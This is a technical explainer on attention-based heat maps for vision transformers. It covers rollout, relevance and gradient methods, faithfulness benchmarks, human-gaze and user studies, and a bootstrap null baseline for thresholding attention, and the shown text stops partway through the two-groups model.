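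Suppose a model has two layers and three tokens: [CLS], sky and hull. In the first layer, the sky token gives 0.9 of its attention to the hull token and 0.1 to itself, while the other two attend only to themselves. In the second, [CLS] gives 0.8 to the sky token and 0.2 to the hull token. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, so the sky token's first-layer weights become 0.55 for sky and 0.45 for hull, and [CLS]'s second-layer weights on those tokens become 0.4 and 0.1. Multiplying through the layers gives 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 for the sky patch and 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.28 for the hull patch. The raw second-layer map shows the sky four times as bright as the hull because it leaves out the first layer, where much of the sky token's content came from the hull.

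In Abnar and Zuidema's small model, rollout raised the last layer's correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. In DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, the correlation with gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the largest possible flow from each input. It did somewhat better in some cases, but its computation time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. Chefer and colleagues left it out of their image experiments because it was too slow.

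### Why rollout can blur

Rollout corrects for the mixing of patches, but it still ignores value vectors and MLP blocks and gives every head the same importance. Multiplying so many averages can also wash out the differences between tokens. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, describe this with the Dobrushin coefficient, half the largest total difference between any two rows:

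$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

When $\kappa$ is close to 0, all the rows are nearly the same. The [CLS] token's map is almost identical to any patch token's, so it reveals little about what [CLS] in particular drew on. A patch that draws heavy attention throughout the network can still stand out in the map. Biccari and colleagues found that the rows became more alike with depth in transformers that predict age from metabolic measurements, but they didn't test image models.

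As an extreme case, suppose that attention is even in the first 11 layers of ViT-Base, and that in the last layer [CLS] gives 0.9 of its attention to the hull token. Each early layer halves the part of a token that rollout credits to its own patch, which leaves 1/2,048 after 11 layers. Rollout then assigns 0.0053 to the hull patch and 0.0051 to every other patch. A little unevenness in the early layers would hide that difference.

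Much of this blur comes from assuming that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. With the 19 per cent mixing that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT-base, about a tenth of each token would still come from its own patch after the 11 even layers, and the hull would be nearly five times as bright as the other patches. The right figure for a vision transformer may not be close to 19 per cent, but there seems to be no good reason to expect exactly 50.

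Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found that some methods that feed more detailed layer maps into rollout produce almost blank results, because small numbers multiplied over many layers approach zero. Their method, SkipPLUS, calculates a separate map from each layer in the upper half of the network to the output, then adds the maps up. The results are less noisy, but the method assumes that a token halfway through the network still represents its own patch, which is the assumption rollout was meant to remove.

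### Bringing in the class

Like the raw map, rollout is the same for every class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* notes that rollout estimates a patch's contribution to the [CLS] token regardless of which class scores highest. But the same patch can raise one class's score and lower another's. Suppose the hull's component is 2 along the "boat" direction and −1 along the "submarine" direction. With a weight of 0.3, the hull adds 0.6 to the boat score and subtracts 0.3 from the submarine score.

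Chefer and colleagues make the map class-specific by combining two signals. One is relevance, which is set to 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, then passed backwards through the network. Each unit's relevance is divided among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If the contributions are 3, 1 and −2, the first input gets three quarters of the relevance, the second a quarter and the third nothing. Residual connections and attention need an extra normalisation, because relevance values can otherwise grow very large or no longer sum to the same total.

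The other signal is the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight, which is positive where more attention would raise the score. The method multiplies relevance $R$ and gradient $\nabla A$ entry by entry, sets negative results to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity:

$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\left[\left(\nabla A^{(l)} \odot R^{(l)}\right)^+\right]$$

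It then multiplies these matrices across the layers, as rollout does, and takes the [CLS] row.

The gradient supplies the value component that the raw map lacks. In the simplified example, the gradient with respect to the hull's weight is its value component, 2, and the gradient for the sky is 0.1. A later method by Chefer's team omits the relevance step and multiplies the gradient by the attention weight, which here gives the true contributions of 0.6 and 0.07. Heads that have no effect on the class get gradients near zero, so they add almost nothing to the average. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients only to weight the heads in rollout.

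Chefer and colleagues' method still discards evidence against the class, since it sets negative results to zero. A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. In the neuron example, the slope is 1 for both the hull and the sail, so multiplying input by gradient credits each with 0.6 even though the output is only 0.2. Using only the last layer, instead of tracing relevance through all of them, made the results moderately worse. Chefer and colleagues attribute most of the method's advantage to combining relevance with gradients.

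Grad-CAM, a method designed for convolutional networks, also gives class-specific maps. It averages gradients over positions to weight a layer's features. In ViT-Base it can't use the patch tokens that leave the last layer, because the classifier doesn't use them and so their gradients are all zero. Wall and colleagues list six places within a single layer where Grad-CAM could take its features, including the layer's output. They examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or similar methods to vision transformers, and most didn't fully specify the calculation. Two heat maps labelled "Grad-CAM" may therefore measure different things.

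### Class-discriminative attention maps

Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, work only with the last layer. Their method, CDAM, multiplies each token that enters the last attention step by the gradient of the class score with respect to that token:

$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_{ij}}$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is component $j$ of token $i$ after layer normalisation, and $f_c$ is the score for class $c$. The result estimates how much the score would fall if the token were set to zero, and would be exact if the score were linear in the token. CDAM keeps negative results, so its maps can show evidence against a class in a second colour.

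Shrinking a token changes both the content it passes on and the attention it draws, and CDAM counts both. Suppose the sky and the hull have logits of 0.85 and 0, which give them attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The gradient formula that Lopardo and colleagues derived for a one-layer model then gives the hull a CDAM score of 0.6 and the sky a score of −0.27. The sky's value vector adds 0.07 to the boat score, but its CDAM score is negative because the sky takes attention that would otherwise go to the hull. A negative score seems sensible if the question is what would happen without the sky.

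The answer depends on what "without" means, though. Adding 1 to both logits changes neither the attention weights nor the boat score, but the CDAM scores become 1.00 and −0.67. This is because shrinking a token to zero also shrinks its logit to zero, and that drop is now larger. Integrated CDAM, a variant, averages the gradients at 50 steps between a zero token and the real one. This accounts for the curvature but still compares the real token with a zero token.

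Brocki and colleagues say that CDAM explains only the last block and the classifier. CDAM also places each token's score at the token's original position, regardless of what information the token has since taken in from other tokens.

### Reading the patch tokens with the classifier

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested whether the content of patch tokens matches their position. They applied the classifier, normally used only on the final [CLS] token, to every patch token and recorded the score for the image's true class. They compared the average score inside the object's outline with the average outside it. For CLIP models, which have no fixed classes, they used each patch's similarity to a caption such as "a photo of a boat".

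| Model | Images in which object patches outscore background (%) |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4 |

These figures measure what the patch tokens contain, not how much attention they receive. The tokens' contents are still connected to attention, because for most of the classifiers the researchers read the tokens output by the second-to-last layer, which the last attention step draws on.

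In DeiT-S/16, the background nearly always looks more like the right class than the object does, while the opposite is true in the larger DeiT-B/16. Poor accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since almost all the classifiers were right on more than 88 per cent of the images. Schaffer and colleagues also ruled out unusually large norms and found no connection with registers, so these are not artifact tokens.

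The paper's theorem shows why we can't conclude that DeiT-S/16 finds its evidence in the background. Schaffer and colleagues constructed a one-layer transformer whose value matrix multiplies every token by a constant. Object patches outscore the background on average when the constant is positive, and the background outscores the object when it is sufficiently negative, yet the model's class scores are identical in both cases. If the hull token has a component of −2 along the "boat" direction and the value matrix multiplies it by −1, the hull passes on 2, as it would if both signs were positive. The classifier gives the hull a misleading score because it scores the token before this multiplication, and the model never uses the token in that form.

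A model's random starting point can decide which version it learns. Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial images, each with an object patch in a noisy background, and sometimes got opposite results from the same data with different starting points. They don't explain why DeiT-S/16 and DeiT-B/16 differ. Their percentage also counts a narrow lead the same as a wide one, so even at 98.4 per cent, the object may not stand out sharply in every image.

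The position of a bright patch on a heat map is evidence about the decision only if the token there still carries information about that part of the image and the value matrix passes that information on in a way that favours the class. The ViT-B/16 result gives some support to the first condition, although the class information in a hull token could have come from elsewhere in the image. There is no such support for DeiT-S/16, where a bright hull and a bright patch of sky are equally hard to interpret without changing the image or the model and measuring the effect on the output.

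## How do attention maps fare when they are tested on images?

Raw attention maps do better than random ones in at least one test of faithfulness, but usually worse than maps that also use gradients. More strikingly, the attention maps of a model trained without labels can outline objects, and a new model that uses another model's attention weights can become almost as accurate as the original. Neither result shows that an attention map explains a particular decision.

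### Outlining objects without labels

In the DINO paper, *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), Caron and colleagues trained a small vision transformer to give matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. They then kept the patches that received 60 per cent of the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer, and compared the resulting mask with the outlines people had drawn around objects in PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard image dataset.

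DINO's attention maps scored an intersection over union of 45.9 per cent, compared with 27.3 per cent for the same network trained on labels and 22.0 per cent for a random baseline. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, DINO scored 44.7 per cent and the supervised network 23.7 per cent.

These scores are for the best head, and finding it requires checking the maps against the outline, so a user who averages the heads shouldn't expect the same result.

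A more serious limitation is that DINO had no classes, so there was no classification for the map to explain. If someone adds a linear classifier that reads the [CLS] vector and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, the attention map will be the same whether the classifier learns to recognise boats or fog. A map that neatly outlines a boat would therefore be a poor explanation for a classification of "fog".

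The supervised network's low score is also hard to interpret. The network may have relied on much more than the object, or its last layer's attention may not show what it relied on. We can't distinguish between these explanations by measuring how much the attention overlaps the object's outline.

### Giving one model another's attention

Li and colleagues tested how much of a trained model's ability lies in its attention weights in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024). The teacher was a ViT-Large trained without labels to reconstruct hidden patches. The student had the same design but started from random weights. For each image, the teacher computed its attention matrices and the student used them instead of its own. The student learned everything else, including the values, the MLP blocks and the classifier, from the ImageNet labels.

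The student reached 85.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.0 for a model trained from scratch and 85.7 for the teacher after further training on the labels. Using the teacher's attention therefore provided more than three quarters of the benefit of pre-training. A student that learned to imitate the teacher's attention, and so didn't need the teacher afterwards, also reached 85.7 per cent.

This is good evidence that attention patterns matter. But the student received matrices from every layer and head, including the weights that patches give to one another. ViT-Large has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 matrices per image. A raw attention map averages only one row from each of the 16 matrices in the last layer.

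The experiment also suggests an argument against reading an attention map as the reason for a model's decision. Suppose two student models use the same teacher's attention, but one is trained to classify objects and the other to classify the weather. Their attention maps will be identical for every photograph, yet they will make different decisions for different reasons. The difference lies in the values and the classifier, which the map doesn't show.

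### How attention compares with other heat maps

Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing parts of the image and comparing several kinds of map. The table combines two sets of results from before 2025. Chefer and colleagues ran removal and overlap tests on ViT-Base, and their removal scores are areas under the accuracy curve, in per cent. Wu and colleagues measured SaCo, which compares groups of pixels removed separately, and averaged it over ViT-Base, ViT-Large and DeiT-Base.

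| Method | Highest scores removed first (lower is better) | Lowest scores removed first (higher is better) | SaCo (higher is better) | Overlap with outlined object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 0.18 | 46.4 |
| Attention rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 0.25 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 | 0.11 | 40.8 |
| Relevance traced to the input | 41.9 | 43.5 | 0.01 | 32.9 |
| Relevance in the last layer only | 19.6 | 50.5 | 0.31 | 57.9 |
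| Relevance combined with gradients | 17.0 | 54.2 | 0.39 | 62.0 |

Raw attention ranks fourth of six in every column, and Chefer and colleagues' own method, in the last row, ranks first. They concluded that attention gives "fragmented and non-competitive explanations", which seems a little harsh, since raw attention beat both Grad-CAM and relevance traced to the input on all their measures. However, Grad-CAM's score depends on how they adapted it to a vision transformer.

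The columns agree surprisingly well, and three of them rank the methods in the same order. Wu and colleagues found only weak correlations between SaCo and the established removal measures, but they compared scores on individual images. Two measures can disagree about which images a method explains well and still agree about which method does better on average.

Chefer and colleagues' tables don't include a random map, so they don't show how much better than chance raw attention was. Wu and colleagues tested random maps, which scored close to zero on SaCo, so raw attention's 0.18 is better than chance but low on a scale that goes up to 1. On the established removal measures, random maps sometimes scored better than advanced methods.

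A test on one photograph of a linnet, a small bird, suggests why. When the researchers removed the 30 per cent of pixels ranked highest, the model's confidence dropped by more than 0.9 whether the ranking came from raw attention, Chefer and colleagues' method or a random map. With so much missing, the picture may have been too unlike the training photographs for the order of removal to matter. When they removed one tenth of the pixels at a time instead, removing the third to sixth tenths in raw attention's ranking barely affected the prediction.

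Wu and colleagues suspect that raw attention emphasised irrelevant objects and background. Artifact tokens could contribute to this, since removing their pixels may barely affect the prediction. The low score is still fair if the map is meant to show which parts of the picture mattered.

The same team tested two ways to improve an attention map. Combining all the layers raised SaCo from 0.18 to 0.25, while adding gradients to the last layer alone raised it to 0.38. Combining all the layers and adding gradients raised it to 0.46. The missing information about the class and the values therefore seems to be a bigger problem than the missing layers.

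### Why the rankings disagree

Results from 2026 are less consistent. *What Helps—and What Hurts* again compared rollout with Chefer and colleagues' method on ViT-Base. When the highest-scoring patches were removed first, the areas were 20.5 per cent for rollout and 17.4 per cent for Chefer and colleagues' method, close to the original 20.1 and 17.0. But rollout did better on overlap with the object, scoring 36.0 per cent against 20.3 per cent.

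The cut-off is probably the main cause. Chefer and colleagues kept every pixel above the map's mean, while *What Helps—and What Hurts* rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and kept everything above 0.5. Suppose the hull covers ten patches, one with a score of 1 and nine with 0.4, and the other 186 patches score 0. The mean is about 0.02, so the mean cut-off keeps all ten hull patches, an overlap of 100 per cent, while the 0.5 cut-off keeps only one, an overlap of 10 per cent.

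The other figures fit this explanation. In the 2026 test, Chefer and colleagues' method marked only 22 per cent of the object, but 91 per cent of the area it marked lay on the object. Rollout marked 47 per cent of the object, and 73 per cent of its marked area lay on the object. In the original paper, the two methods scored similarly, at 86.0 and 84.8 per cent, on a measure that needs no cut-off. The papers also used different annotations, so the cut-off may not explain the whole reversal.

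Results also differ depending on the model, not just the measure. In *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, Jo, Jang and Park (2026) ran deletion and insertion tests on 800 ImageNet photographs with four sizes of vision transformer.

| Model | Deletion, rollout | Deletion, relevance with gradients | Insertion, rollout | Insertion, relevance with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
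| ViT-Tiny | 0.187 | 0.162 | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| ViT-Small | 0.327 | 0.243 | 0.583 | 0.643 |
| ViT-Base | 0.397 | 0.309 | 0.654 | 0.703 |
| ViT-Large | 0.564 | 0.609 | 0.694 | 0.632 |

Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better, so Chefer and colleagues' method outperforms rollout on the three smaller models but does worse on ViT-Large, with the same images and tests. The method's maps were also more diffuse on ViT-Large, where the top tenth of the patches held 24 per cent of the total score, compared with 45 per cent on ViT-Base. Most of these comparisons use ViT-Base, so an advantage measured there may not carry over to a larger model.

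Rollout was diffuse on every size of model, with 22 to 25 per cent of its score in the top tenth of the patches, compared with 10 per cent for an even map. GMAR, which uses gradients to weight the heads before rollout, made little difference, scoring 0.396 for deletion and 0.653 for insertion on ViT-Base. Jo and colleagues' own method uses gradients to adjust the links between individual tokens. It did much better on ViT-Base, with 0.249 for deletion and 0.755 for insertion, but was worse than plain rollout on ViT-Tiny.

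Sometimes a method's ranking clearly depends on the measure. Wu and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a reference image and the real one, was the best method on three measures that remove the highest-scoring pixels first but the worst on one that removes the lowest-scoring pixels first.

SaCo has a similar weakness, because its results depend on how finely the experimenter divides the image. With 5 groups of pixels, raw attention scored 0.32, the same as ATTCAT, a later attention-based method. With 20 groups, raw attention fell to 0.14 and ATTCAT rose to 0.36. A map that separates the important fifth of an image from the rest may still rank smaller areas poorly.

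The choice of what replaces the removed pixels can also affect which method scores higher. In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score and tested three replacements on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. With ViT-Base, Chefer and colleagues' method scored 0.29 with all three. ViT-CX, which builds its maps from the last layer's patch tokens, scored 0.28 with the average colour, 0.31 with black and 0.35 with random pixels.

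Even so, changing the filling didn't reverse large differences between methods. Buratti and colleagues' own method, GradSkip, scored 0.44 or 0.45 with all three fillings. On microscope images of blood cells, it scored 0.39 to 0.49, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Chefer and colleagues' method. This comparison didn't include raw attention or rollout, so it gives no direct evidence of how they perform on medical images.

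Buratti and colleagues also checked whether the brightest point of each map lay on the object, which measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness. It did in 48 per cent of images for AttnLRP, a newer relevance method, and in 77 per cent for Chefer and colleagues' method. Yet their faithfulness scores were about the same (0.26 to 0.30 for AttnLRP and 0.29 for the other). Someone judging the maps by eye would probably prefer Chefer and colleagues' method without good evidence that it describes the model better.

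All of these comparisons except Wu and colleagues' come from papers that introduce a new explanation method, and the new method does best on most of its own paper's tests. The results may still be right, but small leads deserve little weight. The finding that adding gradients usually helps is more secure, because several teams reached it with different tests.

### Do focused heads give better maps?

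Buratti and colleagues measured how unevenly each head distributes its attention, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. A head with fully diffuse attention, spread equally over all patches, scores 0, and one that concentrates on very few scores close to 1. They then compared maps made from particular heads with maps made from all the heads.

Using the most focused quarter of heads raised the difference between the insertion and deletion scores by 0.26 on average, while using the least focused quarter lowered it by 0.09. The gain varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.21, and the correlation between focus and faithfulness was moderate (0.39).

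This supports the idea that averaging over all heads can hide useful information behind diffuse attention. It is compatible with the finding that forcing a language model's attention to be sparse can make it a worse guide to the model, because here only the choice of heads changed. GradSkip did worse when it weighted heads only by how focused they were, scoring 0.33 with the average-colour filling, compared with 0.45 when it weighted focus and gradients equally. Artifact tokens may be one reason, since a head that puts nearly all its attention on a patch of sky is also very focused.

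### Small changes to the image

An explanation is hard to rely on if it changes when the photograph changes too little for anyone to notice. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, showed examples in which a slight adversarial perturbation, a change designed to mislead the model, moved the bright area to the wrong part of the image. They measure stability by how many of the top $k$ patches stay the same:

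$$V_k(x, x') = \frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k(x')|}{k}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the attention vectors before and after the change, and $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ patches with the highest scores. If $k$ is 20 and the two maps share 15 of their top patches, the overlap is 0.75. Two unrelated maps of 196 patches would share about two of their top 20, for an overlap of 0.10.

Hu and colleagues call a vision transformer faithful if this overlap stays above a chosen level and the predicted probabilities stay nearly the same for every sufficiently small perturbation. This defines stability rather than faithfulness in the usual sense. A map that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. If a perturbation makes the model classify a boat as a submarine, a faithful map may well have to change.

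Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones), and give the result to the vision transformer. The added noise is meant to mask the carefully designed perturbation. The vision transformer does not need to be retrained.

They tested this against perturbations that could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The maps came from Chefer and colleagues' method, so these results concern raw attention only indirectly. The remedy improved the results of both pixel-removal tests. The area under the accuracy curve fell from 38.1 to 15.3 per cent when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, and rose from 48.6 to 63.2 per cent when the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first.

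The paper's main comparison of explanation methods is less convincing, and it would be unwise to rank the methods by it. For ViT, the overlap with outlined objects is 0.54 for raw attention, 0.56 for rollout, 0.58 for Grad-CAM, 0.60 for relevance and 0.62 for Chefer and colleagues' method, and the same steps of 0.02 recur across models and datasets. The classification accuracy also rises by 0.01 from each method to the next, although a different heat map can't change the model's answer. Grad-CAM and relevance do better than rollout here, whereas Chefer and colleagues found the opposite by a wide margin.

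Hu and colleagues also prove that enough noise guarantees stability within a certain distance of the original image. If every input value can change at once, the variance of the noise must be larger by a factor equal to the number of values, which is 150,528 for ViT-Base. By that formula, the noise in their experiments was far too small to give a useful guarantee against the perturbations they tested, so the evidence that the method works against them is experimental.

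The remedy can also be slow. One round of adding and removing noise took about 0.32 seconds per image, and Hu and colleagues suggest using many rounds, for example 100,000. Run one after another, that many rounds would take almost nine hours per image. In addition, the map explains the combined system of noise, diffusion model and vision transformer, which may not behave like the vision transformer alone.

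### Do models look where people look?

In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared models' heat maps with human gaze on images of birds, chest X-rays and faces. Twenty-five non-experts tried to tell similar bird species apart, a single radiologist read 1,083 X-rays, and 20 people looked freely at 120 photographs of faces, without having to identify the emotion. None of the models saw the gaze data during training. The vision transformer's maps came from a relevance method rather than raw attention.

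Stefani and colleagues trained every weight of one ViT-Base on X-rays and only the classifier and the [CLS] token of another, keeping the rest frozen. They then compared each model's attention maps with the radiologist's gaze, using a similarity score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 1 means identical. The frozen model's maps were closer to the gaze, at 0.65 against 0.48, but it classified fewer of the 107 test images correctly, 79 against 87.

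Vision Mamba, a network without self-attention, produced the maps most similar to where a radiologist looks, with a similarity of about 0.82. It classified only 68 of the test images correctly, so greater similarity evidently didn't mean better diagnosis.

Vision Mamba's high similarity score may not mean that its maps highlighted the right places. Their correlation with gaze was about −0.01. Stefani and colleagues interpret this to mean that the maps cover the right region but have the wrong pattern of brightness within it. However, a map concentrated on the right region would normally correlate with gaze, because both would be dark elsewhere. The maps may instead be nearly flat. By the paper's similarity formula, a completely flat map would score 0.83 against gaze spread evenly over 70 per cent of the image. Diffuse maps can therefore score well on this measure when gaze is also widely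 spread.

The frozen vision transformer's advantage could partly have the same cause, but the published scores aren't enough to tell. Stefani and colleagues suggest that freezing may give more meaningful explanations of medical images, which seems premature when the evidence comes from one radiologist and a less accurate model. They make a stronger case that accuracy and agreement with gaze should be reported separately, and that a model isn't better simply because it resembles human behaviour.

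Gaze is also an imperfect record of what a person found important. A radiologist may look at a healthy lung for several seconds to rule out a problem, but a heat map of evidence for heart failure needn't highlight that lung. If the model relied on a shortcut, such as a mark left by the X-ray machine, a map that faithfully showed this would agree poorly with the radiologist's gaze.

### Do heat maps help people predict a model?

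Another way to judge an explanation is to test whether it helps people understand the model. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) divided 180 people without a background in computer vision into nine groups. One group saw a bird classifier's predictions without explanations. Five groups also saw heat maps, with a different method for each group, and three saw other kinds of explanation, such as which change to the picture would have led to a different prediction.

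Akula and Zhu then measured trust by asking people which images the model would classify correctly and which it would get wrong, and calculating how often people's answers were right in each case. This measures whether trust is justified, which matters more than whether people feel confident. An explanation that made people trust every prediction would do badly on the images the model got wrong.

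People who saw heat maps did not do significantly better than people who saw no explanation. People did significantly better with explanations based on concepts, such as stripes, or on changes to the image. They rated the usefulness of the five kinds of heat map between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and the three alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4.

The classifier was VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and the heat maps came from methods such as Grad-CAM and relevance propagation. Akula and Zhu call all of these "attention based explanations", but despite the paper's title, none of the maps showed a transformer's attention weights. The study is evidence about heat maps in general. A raw attention map has the same format, so it could well have the same problem. With about 20 people in each group, though, the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

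The experiment also assumed, without testing, that the maps were faithful. A heat map can correctly show that the model relied on a bird's wing without showing what about the wing mattered, so people may still be unable to predict the model's mistakes. In a further test, people compared three networks that differed in reliability but had all given the right answer. Those who saw heat maps were no better than those who saw only the predictions at telling which network was more reliable.

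## How does a bootstrap baseline separate signal from noise?

Chung and Laletin run the model on an image made of random pixels and use the resulting attention weights as a baseline. A patch of the real photograph keeps its weight only if patches of the random image rarely get one as high, and all other weights become zero. The model needs no retraining, only one extra run for each random image.

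### What the bootstrap was for

Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, estimated how much a statistic such as the median would vary if someone collected the data again. Collecting it again is usually impossible, so he treated the sample as the population. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the observed values, with replacement, so some values appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the median of the new sample, then repeats this many times. The spread of these medians estimates the uncertainty of the original one. In 200 simulated trials with samples of 13 numbers, the bootstrap's estimate of the median's typical error averaged 1.01, while the true value was 0.95.

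Chung and Laletin use the bootstrap's resampling to build a null distribution, meaning the scores to expect when there is nothing to find. Resampling the pixels of a boat photograph produces static in the boat's colours, not another photograph of the boat. The resulting scores therefore can't show how much the hull's attention weight would change in a second photograph taken a moment later, which is what a bootstrap in Efron's sense would estimate.

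The paper's "uncertainty measures" of attention scores are closer to a permutation test than to the error bars the name might suggest. In a permutation test, a statistician shuffles the data to destroy any pattern and checks whether the real result stands out. Efron pointed out that his bootstrap is not a permutation, because it draws with replacement. The difference hardly matters for a null image, because both methods remove the boat.

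### Making a null image

There are two ways to make a bootstrap baseline. The non-parametric version draws pixels from the photograph, with replacement, until the new image is the same size. About 37 per cent of the original pixels are left out. The parametric version calculates the mean and standard deviation of the photograph's red, green and blue values, then draws new values from normal distributions with those means and standard deviations. Chung and Laletin used the parametric version in most of their experiments and found that the two versions removed noise about equally well.

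Drawing whole pixels keeps each pixel's three colour values together, so every colour in the null image also occurs in the photograph. Drawing the channels separately can produce purples and greens that a picture of a white boat on blue water doesn't contain. It can also produce impossible values. If a channel's values are drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 60, about 18 per cent will be above 255, the highest value a pixel can have, unless the program clips them.

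Both versions roughly preserve the photograph's overall brightness and contrast but destroy its edges, textures and shapes. The parametric version has one extra setting, a multiplier for the standard deviations. Raising it makes the static harsher, and in Chung and Laletin's tests this made more of the real scores look like noise.

### The procedure

For a photograph with $n$ patches, the method runs as follows.

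1. Run the photograph through the model and record the [CLS] token's attention weight on each patch, $a_1, \dots, a_n$.
2. Make a null image of the same size.
3. Run it through the same model and record its weights in the same way, with the same layer and the same treatment of heads.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ null images, and pool their $Bn$ scores.
5. Calculate the mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of the null scores, and use them to standardise all the scores, real and null.
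6. Set the weight of every patch with a standardised score of zero or less to zero.
7. Calculate a p-value or a local false discovery rate (LFDR) for each patch.
8. Set the weight to zero wherever that number is above a chosen threshold, and leave the other weights as they are.

The standardised score in step 5 is

$$z_i = \frac{a_i - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

so a patch with $z = 2$ has a weight two null standard deviations above the null mean. The p-value is the share of null scores that are higher:

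$$p_i = \frac{\#\{z^* > z_i\}}{Bn}$$

where $z^*$ stands for the standardised null scores. A small p-value means that static rarely draws so much attention to a patch. Standardising doesn't affect the p-value, because it shifts and stretches the real and null scores by the same amounts. Its uses are to set the cut-off in step 6 and to put different images on a common scale.

With one null image of 784 patches, p-values come in steps of 1/784, or about 0.0013. A p-value of 0 then means only that none of the 784 null scores was higher. More null images give finer steps. By this formula, they shouldn't systematically raise or lower the p-values, although Chung and Laletin report that noise removal became weaker as $B$ grew.

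Pooling the null scores treats every position in the image alike. That may be wrong, because position embeddings could make a model attend more to, say, the centre of any image. Using a separate null distribution for each position would fix this, but a p-value of 0.01 would then require at least 100 null images instead of one.

### Eight patches by hand

In an example with eight patches, one null image gives the scores 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.15, which have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.015. The table shows the weights in the real photograph and what happens to them.

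| Patch | Weight | $z$ | $p$ | Threshold of 0.3 | Threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 18.3 | 0 | kept | kept |
| 2 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0 | kept | kept |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.25 | kept | removed |
| 4 | 0.08 | −3.0 | 1 | removed | removed |
| 5 | 0.06 | −4.3 | 1 | removed | removed |
| 6 | 0.05 | −5.0 | 1 | removed | removed |
| 7 | 0.04 | −5.7 | 1 | removed | removed |
| 8 | 0.04 | −5.7 | 1 | removed | removed |

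Only the third patch's result depends on the threshold. Two of the eight null scores, 0.14 and 0.15, are higher than its weight of 0.13, so its p-value is 2/8. Two more null scores equal 0.13, and counting them would raise the p-value to 4/8, so the patch would fail both thresholds. Real attention weights have so many decimal places that ties almost never happen.

Chung and Laletin used a threshold of 0.3 for both p-values and the LFDR in their main tests, and they call these values rather arbitrary. A p-value threshold of 0.3 is lenient compared with the customary 0.05. If every patch were pure noise, about three in ten would still pass.

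### The first cut-off is the average

The real and null weights in the example have the same mean, 0.125, because softmax weights always sum to 1. Step 6, which removes patches with $z$ of zero or less, therefore removes every patch with below-average attention. We could identify those patches without a null image. In the example, this step removes all five patches that fail at a threshold of 0.3.

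The two means can differ slightly in practice, because the map leaves out the [CLS] token's weight on itself. If that weight is 0.1 for the photograph and 0.3 for the static, the patch weights sum to 0.9 for the photograph and 0.7 for the static. Registers could have the same effect. Dividing each map by its own total would make the means equal again.

The null image supplies the spread and shape of the null distribution, which determine how far above average a patch must be to pass. How much this adds depends on the threshold. Suppose a head's logits on static are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The softmax then skews the weights, so only about 31 per cent are above the mean. A patch with exactly average attention would have a p-value of 0.31, so a threshold of 0.3 would remove hardly anything that step 6 had missed. Averaging over heads should make the distribution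 more symmetrical. If the null distribution is normal, a threshold of 0.3 requires a $z$ of about 0.5.

All of this assumes that standardising comes before min-max rescaling. Rescaling first would stretch the null scores in the example over the whole range, giving them a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The real weights would become 1, 0.44, 0.25 and so on, with a mean of 0.24. The second patch would then have a $z$ of −0.19 and disappear, although its original weight was higher than every null score. Anyone who repeats the method should therefore standardise the raw weights and rescale only for display.

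### The local false discovery rate

A p-value compares one patch with the null scores and ignores the rest of the photograph. The LFDR also takes into account how many real patches have similar scores. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, explains it with a model in which every case belongs to one of two groups, null or non-null. He writes about genes, but the cases could equally be patches. If $\pi_0$ is the share of null cases, the scores as a whole have the density

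$$f(z) = \pi_0 f_0(z) + (1 - \pi_0) f_1(z)$$

where $f_0$ describes the null scores and $f_1$ the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a case with score $z$ is null is

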